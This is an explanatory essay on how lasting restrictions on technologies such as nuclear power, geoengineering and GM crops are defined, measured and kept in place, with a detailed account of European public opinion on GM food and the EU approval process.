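# Why lasting public restrictions on a powerful technology hold or erode

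## What a lasting restriction on one technology is, and how its durability is judged

A restriction on a technology is any rule or norm that keeps people from researching, building or using it. Most come from governments, through a statute, a treaty or a refusal to grant licences. Scientists have imposed some on their own work, and protest movements have won others in public votes. Some restrictions have held for decades even though plenty of people wanted the technology. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country still has no working reactor. Hardly any farmers in the European Union grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Dozens of countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. Other restrictions ended within a year, or remained officially in place while the work continued.

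Lawyers and historians have long studied individual cases of technology restriction. In the 2020s, researchers worried about artificial intelligence (AI) began to collect these cases because they bear on an old claim that any technology worth having will get built. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, put the claim in the title of a blog post, "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism* (2025), answers that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. The historical record can't settle this disagreement without some agreement on what a restriction is and what it means for one to hold.

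### Bans, moratoria and phase-outs

A ban stands until someone repeals it, while a moratorium is temporary, with an end date or a condition for lifting it. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, the legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016) place a moratorium halfway between consent and prohibition. Afterwards, the activity may resume, resume under controls, or stop for good. A moratorium's drafters must decide which activities it covers, who must obey it and what will end it. It can end after a set period, such as ten years, after an outside event, such as warming beyond 2.5 degrees, or by a vote.

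In practice, a moratorium can be hard to distinguish from a ban. In 2023 the Overshoot Commission, an international panel on climate policy, proposed a moratorium with no end date on large-scale geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset warming. According to Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023), the moratorium would last until there was enough research to support an informed decision and an adequate system of governance, and nobody could have defined those conditions more exactly in advance. That may be true, but an opponent can always declare a vague condition unmet, and then the moratorium works like a ban.

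Supporters' aims for a moratorium matter as much as its wording. Herzog and Parson sort their twelve historical cases into moratoria that allow time to assess a risk, those that state a position in a conflict of principle, and those that help parties with known material interests strike a bargain. New evidence can end a moratorium meant to assess a risk, but it has much less effect when the objection is one of principle. Supporters don't always admit which kind they want. When governments suspended the dumping of low-level radioactive waste at sea in 1983, they said they were waiting for a scientific assessment. The experts eventually reported no evidence of significant harm, but the governments still banned dumping.

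A de facto moratorium is a halt that no law declares. Twelve EU member states created one in 1999 by announcing that they would hold up new approvals of GM crops, though the EU's official position is that no moratorium existed. A halt can also result from neglect. US regulations of 1975 made federal money for embryo research conditional on review by an ethics board. The board's charter and funding ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so embryo research could not get the review it needed to receive federal money.

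A phase-out, finally, is a plan to close existing installations by set dates and build no new ones, as Germany did with its reactors.

Any of these can apply to research, development or use, and the choice of stage matters a great deal. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a geoengineering moratorium, all of which cover large-scale deployment. The strictest would also stop the smallest field experiment, and a few are vague enough to include computer modelling. Some proposals decide which research to permit by the size of the experiment, which an inspector could measure, while others go by the researcher's purpose, which is much harder to police. Restricting one stage can also affect another. In the cases reviewed in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, limits on use also slowed development, because engineers learn to make a technology cheaper and safer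 by making more of it.

### Formal life and effective life

A restriction's formal life is how long it stays officially in force, and its effective life is how long it changes what people do. The moratorium on commercial whaling has had a long formal life, but its effect has been uneven because the most determined whaling countries found ways to keep hunting, though they take far fewer whales than before.

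People can also treat a restriction as stricter than it formally is. For centuries English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Geoengineering is a milder case. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, invited governments to consider guidance against it. The invitation is not binding and allows some small-scale research, but Just Security, a legal website, cites it as an example of how people remember such decisions as stricter than they were.

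Restrictions end in several ways, of which repeal is the most visible. A moratorium can expire. Lawmakers or officials can make a carve-out, an exception or new category that frees only part of the technology. President George W. Bush, for example, allowed federal funding for work on existing embryonic stem-cell lines but kept the ban on funding work on new ones. The authorities can also stop enforcing a rule, or never start. In October 1993 Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons of radioactive waste into the Sea of Japan, and its environment minister answered complaints by saying that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had not joined it. A party can also break a restriction in secret, as the Soviet Union had done for years by dumping the same kind of waste.

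Secret violations make durability hard to measure. The Soviet dumping came to light in a 1993 report, a decade after the moratorium began, so an observer in 1990 would have overrated the Soviet record and had no way of knowing it. When a restriction applies to states that keep their laboratories and waste sites closed, any estimate of its effective life remains provisional for a long time.

### Why age proves little

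A restriction with a long effective life may still show almost nothing about durability, because a ban on something nobody wants is easy to keep. Judging durability therefore requires measuring the temptation, which is the gain an actor expects from using the restricted technology minus the gain from the best permitted alternative. If a power company would earn 100 million euros a year from a forbidden reactor and 95 million from a permitted gas plant, the temptation is 5 million a year, regardless of what reactors are worth in general.

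The United States kept to the 1983 moratorium on sea dumping, but this is weak evidence of restraint because it had already stopped in 1970, when it concluded that dumping was not the cheapest way to get rid of the waste. Britain is a more useful case for understanding what can sustain a restriction, because it meant to carry on dumping despite the moratorium and gave up when the seafarers' union refused to handle the waste.

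AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term course of AI, has turned this idea into a test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of "concerns about downsides that wouldn't directly affect that actor". Such concerns include ethical objections, risks to people who have no recourse, and risks that the decision-maker doesn't personally believe in. A company that drops a product because it might blow up the company's own factory doesn't qualify. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading. They then pick a promising one and record how much value the actor gave up and why.

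The researcher Jeffrey Heninger has taken three cases through the whole process. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that going without geoengineering will lose the world 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year in value by mid-century. For countries that refused nuclear power, the estimated loss is 1 to 10 billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. For human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, the estimated loss from not running them early in the COVID-19 pandemic is 1 to 10 trillion dollars and 100,000 to a million lives. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates. A longer list of plausible cases, including airships, fracking, land mines and the genetic engineering of humans, has yet to be investigated.

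AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who would have made the money, and it leaves open whether the temptation was nearer 10 billion dollars or a trillion. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which power companies can't bill for. Vaccines two months earlier would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have sold many more doses. However, drug companies do spend billions a year on trials, and some public bodies exist to improve public health, which means they would count lives saved as a gain. The cases are therefore better evidence of resistance to temptation by governments than by firms.

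The wording of the test also makes it hard to apply to companies and regulators. Once a law carries penalties, a company that obeys it is protecting itself, because the downside of disobeying would fall on the company. Any temptation resisted is then the lawmakers' and not the company's. Regulators fit the test poorly too. AI Impacts observes that they are blamed for an approval that goes wrong and get little credit for one that goes well, so caution is in their own interest. Applied strictly, the test fits legislatures, voters, and scientists who hold back when no law requires it.

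### Counting what nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI, casts the net much wider in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He separates technologies that came late from technologies that people envisaged and then dropped. The late ones he sorts by cause:

- Nobody saw the opportunity. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
- Inventors and investors were unsure of the law, as with the English sawmills.
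- Local taste went against the technology. Electric cars had as much of the US market as petrol cars in the 1900s and then lost it, partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine.
- A government decided against it. His example is a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan.
- Officials fought among themselves, which delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles.
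- Earlier choices had already drawn away the money and attention, which may have held back neural networks for decades.

His list of abandoned projects includes radiological "death dust", a ten-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have started or considered.

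Maas thinks even this list is too short, because it includes only publicly documented cases. Weapons that were never built are easier to overlook than those that were, and get a footnote at most. Observers also explain restraint away by assuming that the technology could never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could. Maas therefore concludes that people underestimate how often restraint has happened, and that it has been more common than rational self-interest would predict.

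The argument about missing records is sound, but it supports only a claim about abandonment, which is much broader than restraint. Hardly any of the technologies that arrived late would pass the AI Impacts test, since nobody knowingly gave up the flying shuttle for the sake of others. Maas concedes that some actors stopped because they thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of infighting or diplomatic haggling. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in "a few cases". A sceptic can fairly say that much of what is called restraint happened because the technology made poor economic sense.

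Both projects are also biased toward cases where restraint succeeded, because they set out to find technologies that people held back from. Nobody has compiled a matching list of technologies that alarmed people at the time but went ahead anyway, and without it we can't tell how often restraint succeeds. Herzog and Parson instead selected moratoria that had been put into effect, regardless of outcome, so their twelve cases include some that failed. But they excluded moratoria that were only proposed, along with any that lacked wide debate or enough literature, so their sample can't show how often demands for restraint go unmet.

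Better evidence about individual cases might remove these biases, but counting more cases won't. Such evidence could be papers from the time of the decision that show what the actor expected to gain, or the example of a similar country that went ahead and profited. France built reactors on a large scale while Italy gave them up, so France's experience gives some idea of what Italy turned down. Geoengineering has no such comparison. Opponents of experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, and AI Impacts points out that the evidence is missing because of the opposition. A restriction on research can thus hide the value of what it restricts, making the temptation look smaller than it might have been.

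### The dilemma of control

The timing of a restriction on a technology affects how well a society can justify it and how hard it is to impose. The standard account comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it. The best-known wording, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), is "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

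The two halves have a common cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that a technology's effects become apparent only as firms build it, sell it, scale it up and work it into the economy. The same process creates the owners, employees and customers who will resist a change. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, describes governments as choosing between too little regulation, which may expose citizens to harm, and too much, which may limit innovation or drive it abroad.

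Early and late restrictions therefore have different weaknesses. Biologists suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different sources, in 1974, two years after the first successful ones. No industry existed to fight the suspension, but there was also little evidence to support it, and within a few years it became clear that the biologists had overestimated the danger. In 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear reactors after decades of operation, when it knew the technology well and had invested heavily in it.

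Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma of control. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies that they can correct after a mistake, for instance many small plants over a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma and skip these remedies. The same advice applies to restrictions. Just Security warns that a moratorium on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, one form of geoengineering, would be hard to undo even if its drafters were careful. If so, a restriction can become entrenched much as a technology can, and it may outlast the reasons for it.

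### Eleven cases

In several of the cases below, the restriction was formally in force for a different length of time than it was effective. Herzog and Parson follow six of these cases up to 2016: recombinant DNA, sea dumping, whaling (an industry more than a technology), cloning, GM crops and gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities such as spreading between mammals.

| Restricted activity | Start | Form | Who must comply | Status (for open cases, year of latest information) |
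|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1972 | Treaty ban | States that joined | In force (2025); the Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Voluntary moratorium | Scientists worldwide | Lifted for most experiments in 1975; safety guidelines took its place |
| Dumping radioactive waste at sea | 1983 | Voluntary moratorium, then a treaty ban from 1993 | Parties to the London Convention on dumping | Ban in force (2025) |
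| Commercial whaling | 1986 | Moratorium, through catch limits of zero | Members of the International Whaling Commission that did not object | Formally in force (2025); Norway hunts under an objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019 |
| Nuclear power in Italy | 1987 | Ban after a referendum | The state and power companies | No working reactor; the government proposed a return to nuclear power (2025) |
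| Heritable genome editing in Europe | 1997 | Treaty ban, in the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention | States that ratified | In force (2025) |
| Human reproductive cloning in the US | 1997 | Ban on federal funding, plus a voluntary moratorium | Federally funded laboratories; others by choice | No federal statute, but bans or limits in several states (2016) |
| New GM crop approvals in the EU | 1999 | De facto moratorium | Companies that seek approval | Ended in 2004; national bans on growing the crops outlived it |
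| Geoengineering | 2010 | Non-binding treaty decision | Nobody; it invites governments to hold back | Reaffirmed since |
| Nuclear power in Germany | 2011 | Phase-out | Reactor operators | Complete; the last reactors closed in April 2023 |
| Gain-of-function research in the US | 2014 | Pause in federal funding | Federally funded laboratories | Lifted in 2017; the president ordered a new pause (2025) |

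## Why public support for restraint forms, lasts or fades

The EU's halt on new GM crops in 1999 followed three years in which many Europeans turned against GM food. This change of opinion is unusually well documented because the European Commission had paid for surveys on biotechnology since 1991, which cover the years before the dispute, its height and a decade later.

In the mid-1980s, when most Europeans had never heard of genetic modification, a few campaign groups were already pressing for regulation, including the West German Greens and Britain's Green Alliance. Politicians mostly ignored them, and Europe had almost no rules on the subject until 1990. When the public began to listen in 1996, these groups had about ten years' practice in arguing against GM crops.

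### The turn against GM food, 1996–1999

A trigger event is an accident, scandal or product launch after which opposition to a technology grows quickly. Europe had three within about a year. In March 1996, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE (mad cow disease). The first shipments of GM crops arrived the same year. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland presented Dolly, a cloned sheep.

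None of these events showed that a GM crop had hurt anybody. BSE spread through cattle feed, and supporters of cloning sheep hoped to get medicines from the milk. Gaskell, the social psychologist who led the surveys, suggests in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000) that BSE had made people nervous about what they ate. The imports then came without labels, so nervous shoppers could not avoid them.

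Gaskell also describes how newspapers around the world covered Dolly with the same three or four photographs and much the same commentary. One British paper celebrated a world first in its headline, but within a day the papers were using phrases like "Hitler's dream", and within three days they were writing about eugenics and designer babies. He doubts that readers simply absorb such messages, but he thinks the images stay with them and shape how they picture a whole field of science.

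The campaigns were small. Protesters dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's offices, and others blocked ships or tore up trial plots, but there seem to have been no marches of tens of thousands of people. Monsanto spent 5 million dollars on a European advertising campaign in 1998, to little effect. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Vandalism made trials more expensive, though companies also had less reason to test crops that governments weren't going to approve.

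Supermarkets then gave the campaigners their most visible success. Iceland, a small British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the big chains had followed by the spring of 1999. According to Gaskell, the chains were protecting their competitive position more than responding to any evidence about safety. But their customers took the withdrawal as a sign that the ingredients were unsafe, telling his team in discussion groups, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

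It is hard to say how much each of these influences mattered, because the surveys were three years apart. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) helps a little. It tracks general optimism about biotechnology with an index, calculated as the percentage of optimists minus the percentage of pessimists, divided by the percentage who gave any view. In Britain the index was 53 in 1991, 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999. Optimism had dropped substantially before Dolly, and at least some of that drop probably came before the BSE announcement too. The trigger events sped up a decline that had already begun.

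The surveys also found that Europeans in 1999 were neutral about GM crops but firmly against GM food. That fits a food scare better than it fits the campaigners' environmental message. Dolly can't have been enough on its own, since Americans presumably saw the same photographs and kept eating GM food with little fuss. Gaskell points out that the United States had settled its regulations before the crops reached the market, while European governments were still arguing about theirs.

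Harrison (2023) estimates in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that protesters raised the probability of the EU moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. The figure is his own judgement, not a calculation others could repeat, and he discloses that he has taken part in protests against AI. The estimate is plausible, because someone had to connect public fears about mad cow disease and the cloning of a sheep with genetically modified soya. But it can't be tested, because we can't observe what would have happened in the 1990s without Greenpeace.

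### Counting the opponents

The best-known figures on the turn in opinion come from a survey that asked whether GM food was useful, whether it was risky, whether it was morally acceptable and whether it should be encouraged. Opponents called it risky and answered no to the other three questions. Supporters said it was not risky and answered yes to the rest, while "risk-tolerant supporters" answered yes to all four. The researchers called these three groups the "decided public" and left everyone else out.

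The table gives opponents as a percentage of the decided public in nine countries, calculated from support figures that Gaskell and colleagues published in 2006. On this measure, opposition in the EU rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 | 76 | 88 |
| Belgium | 28 | 53 | 44 | 55 |
| Britain | 33 | 53 | 37 | 52 |
| France | 46 | 65 | 70 | 71 |
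| Spain | 20 | 30 | 26 | 26 |
| Germany | 44 | 51 | 52 | 70 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | 35 | 52 |
| Sweden | 58 | 59 | 42 | 68 |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | 53 | 75 |

Opposition to GM food grew in all fifteen EU member states between 1996 and 1999, and by ten points or more in nine of them. It grew very little in Austria and Sweden, because most people there who had an opinion were already opposed before the controversy began. Britain's figure in the 1999 survey was 53%, not the 51% given in some later accounts.

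Only about half of the people interviewed belonged to the decided public. As a share of all respondents, opponents rose from 20% to 24%, while the two kinds of supporter together fell from 32% to 21%. The share who fitted none of the three groups grew from 48% to 55%. Opposition hardened in some countries, but across the EU the turn against GM food was mostly a loss of support.

The survey interviews took place in November 1999, according to *Biotechnology and the European public* by Allum, Bauer and colleagues. By then several governments had banned individual GM crops, the supermarkets had removed GM food from their shelves, and the moratorium was about five months old. Some of the opposition the survey recorded may therefore have resulted from the restrictions rather than caused them.

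### Dread, unfamiliarity and knowledge

People fear some technologies much more than their accident records seem to justify. The standard explanation goes back to the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who began in the 1970s to ask people to rate the risks of many activities and technologies. Their respondents cared about much more than the number of deaths. They judged a risk more harshly if they dreaded it, which usually meant it seemed uncontrollable and possibly catastrophic. Unfamiliar risks also worried them, especially those with invisible or delayed effects.

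GM food fits this description fairly well. In 1999, Gaskell's team asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement borrowed from research on dread: "I dread the idea of GM food." Among opponents, 84% agreed, but so did 41% of the risk-tolerant supporters and 31% of the outright supporters, so many people supported GM food despite feeling some dread. The result for opponents is also less informative than it looks, because someone who has just told an interviewer that GM food is risky and immoral is unlikely to deny dreading it, and a single interview can't show whether the dread or the opposition came first.

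If people opposed a technology mainly because it was unfamiliar, opinion should improve as they get used to it. There are signs of this for some technologies. In 2005, Europeans who had heard of gene therapy or nanotechnology liked them noticeably better than those who hadn't. But Gaskell and colleagues found no significant difference in support for GM food between people who had heard of it and people who hadn't. Those who had were slightly more likely to call it risky, though most of what they had heard was public dispute about it.

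People can have heard of a product without knowing the science behind it, and the evidence on how much they know is mostly American. Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, cite a quiz of four true-or-false questions about biotechnology on which Americans scored 60.8%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In another survey, 54% said they knew very little or nothing about it.

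Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) compared what people knew about science with how well they thought they understood GM food. They concluded that the most extreme opponents knew the least and thought they knew the most, which would help explain why such people don't look for new information. However, the finding applies to extreme opponents, not ordinary shoppers, and a correlation can't show that teaching people genetics would change their minds. People may also overrate their understanding because they already feel strongly.

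### "No matter how great the benefits"

A more radical explanation is that many opponents don't weigh risks at all. Scott et al. wanted to know how many people regard genetic modification as simply wrong, as most people regard selling human organs. In the summer of 2013 they surveyed 1,022 Americans online, representative of the population by age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks.

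The test consisted mainly of two statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. One was "I do not oppose this." The other was that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Scott et al. excluded the 56 people who agreed with both, which left 803. Of these, 515 (64%) opposed genetic engineering, and 366 of the opponents (71%) wanted it prohibited regardless of the benefits and risks. Scott et al. call these 366 people absolutist.

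Scott et al. also asked people to imagine somebody eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk and rate their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Absolutists were also more easily disgusted by things unrelated to GM food. Scott et al. infer that for many people the objection resembles a taboo, and that arguments about risks and benefits won't persuade them.

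If they are right, a restriction on GM food could last almost indefinitely, since neither a good safety record nor a new crop would weaken its support. But other psychologists soon disputed the result. In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the same data and found that support for legal restrictions depended far more on how risky people thought GM food was than on how disgusting they found it. In a regression across the whole sample, perceived risk had a coefficient of 0.49 and disgust 0.09. Among the supposed absolutists, the coefficients were 0.56 and 0.08. The coefficient for perceived risk was only 0.41 among other opponents, so the supposed absolutists' views were more closely tied to perceived risk.

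Gray and Schein's explanation is that people can't really imagine the world the survey question describes. Anyone would say that child prostitution should stay illegal however great its benefits, but they still oppose it because it harms children. Likewise, someone who believes that GM food causes cancer may promise to reject it whatever the benefits without having imagined a harmless version. Scott and her co-authors dispute this reading. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* sides with the critics and argues that people oppose GM food because they think it is unsafe and has little value.

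The largest figures for absolutism come from Europe. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin surveyed 1,599 people in representative samples from France, Germany and the United States. They report that 93.1% of French opponents and 87.4% of German opponents said they would prohibit GM food regardless of its risks and benefits. The study appeared in 2025, but the same researchers presented a comparison of the three countries in 2019, so the answers may have been collected several years before publication. The study also relies on people's accounts of their own reasoning, which Gray and Schein object to.

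The European Commission's surveys offer a partial check, because they included questions about particular benefits. In 2005, 56% of Europeans said they would buy GM food if it were healthier, and 51% if it contained less pesticide residue, far more than the 27% who agreed that GM food should be encouraged. Others would not buy it for any of the reasons offered (health, pesticides, the environment, official approval and price). Gaskell and colleagues found that this group made up about 40% or more of the public in Austria, Greece, Hungary, Germany, Latvia and Poland, but a far smaller share in the Netherlands and the Czech Republic.

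Absolutism also can't fully explain the opposition, because opinion moved too much. Among Britons who took a side, the share of opponents went from 33% to 53%, back to 37% and up to 52% again within nine years. Those swings are too large to be noise in samples of a thousand people. There is probably a core of opponents who won't change their minds, and it is larger in Austria or Germany than in Britain. Many others think GM food is dangerous or pointless but might think differently about another product.

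People who object to GM foods on safety grounds aren't easy to persuade either. European regulators had assessed these foods for years by 2010, yet the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* found that beliefs about safety still separated opponents from supporters more than anything else. Objections that really are moral may also be open to argument. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019), in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, report that such opposition does respond to counter-arguments, provided they are also moral.

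### Why medicine kept its support

The same Europeans who turned against GM food still approved of genetic engineering in medicine. In 1999, 53% of the decided public opposed GM food and 34% opposed GM crops, but only 13% opposed medicines made by modified bacteria, such as insulin for diabetics, and 8% opposed genetic testing. In 2005 the decided public still favoured gene therapy by four to one, although respondents on average thought it risky.

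Public support for restrictions therefore depends on a technology's perceived benefits as well as its perceived risks. Diabetics know what insulin does for them, but the early GM crops resisted insects or weedkillers, which helped farmers and offered shoppers nothing new. Gaskell calls usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods, and thinks the lack of any benefit may even have made the risks look worse. In 2005, only 36% of Europeans said they would buy GM food if it were cheaper, the least popular of the five reasons in the survey, though price may matter more to people when they are actually shopping.

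One survey question from 2005 comes close to an experiment, because it asked about the same technique that people rejected in their food but for a different use. It described GM plants grown in closed greenhouses to make medicines. Sixty-two percent of respondents approved, either under the usual government rules or under tighter ones, and 27% disapproved. However, the question made approval easy, because respondents could ask for stricter regulation as part of their answer, and the question on GM food did not offer that option.

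But a medical purpose isn't always enough to win public support. When Gaskell's team asked in 1999 about cloning animals such as sheep to get medicines from their milk, public opinion in most countries was against it, while cloning human cells to repair a patient's own body got moderate support. Respondents evidently cared about what was being altered as well as who would benefit. After two years of stories about Dolly, cloning a whole animal may have seemed like a step towards cloning a person.

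### Opinion after 1999

By 2002 the dispute looked as if it might be ending. Opposition had fallen in most of the fifteen member states, by 16 points in Britain and 17 in both Sweden and Austria. But between 2002 and 2005 it rose by 18 points in Germany and 17 in the Netherlands, where opinion had changed relatively little in the 1990s. No new event like the cloning of Dolly the sheep or the mad cow crisis explained the rise. Gaskell and colleagues attribute it to a fall in the number of risk-tolerant supporters, who had seen a danger and accepted it. A trigger event may be needed to start a turn against a technology, but opposition can evidently grow later without one.

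Up to 2010, the European Commission used a simpler measure, the share of people with an opinion who agreed that GM food should be encouraged. In France this share fell from 43% in 1996 to 28% in 1999 and 16% in 2010. Over the same years it fell from 47% to 42% to 22% in Germany, and from 66% to 58% to 35% in Spain, which has grown GM maize for years. In Britain it fell from 52% to 37% but then recovered to 44%, the highest in the EU.

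In 2010, 23% of all respondents across the EU were for encouraging GM food and 61% were against, according to the report's chart. Figures of 27% and 57% are given in the text next to the chart, but those are the chart's figures for 2005, and using them for 2010 hides a small further decline in support.

Comparisons over time need care for other reasons. The 1999 survey described GM food as food that might be higher in protein, keep longer or taste different. By 2005 the description mentioned resistance to plant disease, better quality and faster growth, and some of these benefit only the farmer. The two measures of support also give very different levels. British support in 2005 was 48% of the decided public but 35% of everyone with an opinion, so comparing a year from one series with a year from the other can create a false rise or fall.

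Wording affects people's answers even within a single survey. Half the people in the 2005 survey heard the term "biotechnology" and half heard "genetic engineering". Optimism was 8 points higher for "biotechnology" across Europe, and more than 20 points higher in Germany, Austria and three other countries.

General questions about biotechnology are a poor guide to opinion on GM food. The share of Europeans who expected biotechnology to improve their lives fell to 41% in 1999 and was back at 52% by 2005, but support for GM food fell between 2002 and 2005. Gaskell and colleagues wonder whether people had begun to associate the word "biotechnology" with medical breakthroughs rather than crops.

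Falling attention also doesn't necessarily mean falling opposition. When GM food gets less news coverage, fewer people will name it as a worry. They may have come to accept it, or they may still oppose it but be worrying about something else. Only asking people about GM food itself can show which is true. Europeans were still aware of the subject in 2010, when 82% had heard of GM food and 55% had talked about it or looked for information. There is much less evidence from later years. The study by Inbar and colleagues suggests that the remaining opponents in France and Germany feel as strongly as ever, but it was designed to examine the character of opposition and doesn't continue the older series.

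### Does a restriction need supporters?

The United States suggests that public opposition is not enough to produce restrictions. In 2013, 64% of the Americans surveyed by Scott et al. opposed genetic engineering of plants and animals, and nearly half said that it should be prohibited whatever the benefits. American farmers were nevertheless growing GM crops on tens of millions of hectares. In the EU, 61% of respondents opposed encouraging GM food in 2010, a similar level of opposition as far as the different questions can be compared, but hardly any farmers grew GM crops. Expressing opposition in a survey takes little effort, and most of the Americans who did so evidently didn't campaign or vote on the issue.

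Keeping a restriction in place seems to take less support than winning one. British opposition fell to 37% of the decided public in 2002, but the moratorium continued for another two years because EU approval law didn't depend on British opinion. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported GM crops, wanted it lifted badly enough to bring a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization in 2003. But European voters showed little sign of wanting the same, and even in 2010 supporters of GM food were a minority in every EU country. A shopper who sees no advantage in a GM tomato gives up nothing by going without it, and so isn't resisting a temptation in AI Impacts' sense. Seed companies, some farmers and foreign exporters were tempted, but they had few votes in Europe.

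A restriction may also produce some of its own support. Gaskell and colleagues ask whether the EU moratorium on approvals made people more suspicious by suggesting that something was wrong. The supermarkets made their customers more suspicious in the same way. The European Commission found in 2010 that support for GM food was generally low in countries with national bans and higher where farmers grew GM crops. Bans may reduce support, or governments may ban what their voters already dislike. Austrians, at least, disliked GM food before the moratorium began.

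Support that rests on indifference is vulnerable once people can see what they are missing. Higher electricity bills can have that effect for nuclear power, and a better product might for crops. The 2010 survey described two kinds of disease-resistant apple that would need less pesticide. Among people with an opinion, 33% supported the one with a gene from another species, such as a bacterium or an animal, and 55% supported the one with a gene from wild crab apples. Austria was among the countries where a majority supported the crab-apple version, although 75% of Austrians with an opinion had opposed GM food five years earlier.

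## How decision rules keep a restriction in place

Public opinion could end the EU's halt on GM crops only by changing how governments voted. The effect of those votes depended on the default, which is the outcome the rules prescribe when there is no majority for a different one. If a restriction continues by default, its supporters need only a blocking minority, enough votes to stop a decision but not to pass one, whereas if it lapses by default, they have to win a majority at each renewal.

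### From application to decision

Two laws govern the approval of GM crops in the EU. Directive 2001/18 covers the release of GM organisms into the environment. Regulation 1829/2003 covers food and animal feed, though a company can also use it to apply for permission to grow a crop. Under the regulation, an application goes through these steps:

1. The company sends a national authority its safety studies, a method for detecting the crop and a plan for monitoring any effects on the environment.
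2. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks. It has six months, but the clock stops whenever it asks for more data, so an opinion can take years.
3. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision within three months. It can depart from EFSA's opinion if it explains why.
4. Officials from the member states vote on the draft. They can approve it only by a qualified majority, which is a good deal more than half.
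5. If they don't approve it, the Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee of more senior officials, who can approve or reject it by a qualified majority. Before 2011, appeals went to ministers in the Council, where the national governments meet.
6. If the appeal produces no qualified majority in either direction, the Commission decides.

By 2015, member states had almost never reached a qualified majority on authorising a GM product, so the decision usually fell to the Commission, which had approved dozens of products for import after deadlocked votes. The Commission has been far more reluctant to let European farmers grow GM crops, although the voting rules are the same.

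### How five governments stopped approvals

An earlier directive, from 1990, also left deadlocked cases to the Commission. In January 1997 the Commission used this power to authorise an insect-resistant maize over the objections of almost every government. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize within weeks under a safeguard clause, which let a country provisionally ban an approved product if it had good reason to think the product dangerous.

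The EU approved its last GM crops of the decade in 1998. Twelve governments backed the moratorium of June 1999. Five of them (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) went furthest, declaring that they would hold up every new approval until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together these five had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council. A qualified majority required 62, so any group with 26 votes could block one.

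The five governments could deadlock a vote by preventing a majority, but legally that was not enough to stop an approval. If ministers failed to act within three months, the Commission was supposed to approve the crop itself, as it had in 1997. Instead, it largely stopped sending applications to a vote, and the halt lasted because it chose not to break the deadlock.

The two newer laws met many of the governments' demands. Directive 2001/18 required a fuller assessment of environmental risks, monitoring after approval and a new application every ten years. Regulation 1829/2003 gave EFSA its central role and required labels even on food in which no test could find modified DNA. In May 2004 the Commission ended the halt by approving imports of a GM sweetcorn, after ministers had again failed to agree.

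The exporting countries' case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) continued anyway. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had in practice kept a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, causing "undue delay" in handling applications. The panel also ruled against nine bans that six countries had imposed under the safeguard clause. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed those products, and the bans were not based on an adequate risk assessment. But the panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval for them. The EU could comply by deciding applications faster, and it had already resumed approvals.

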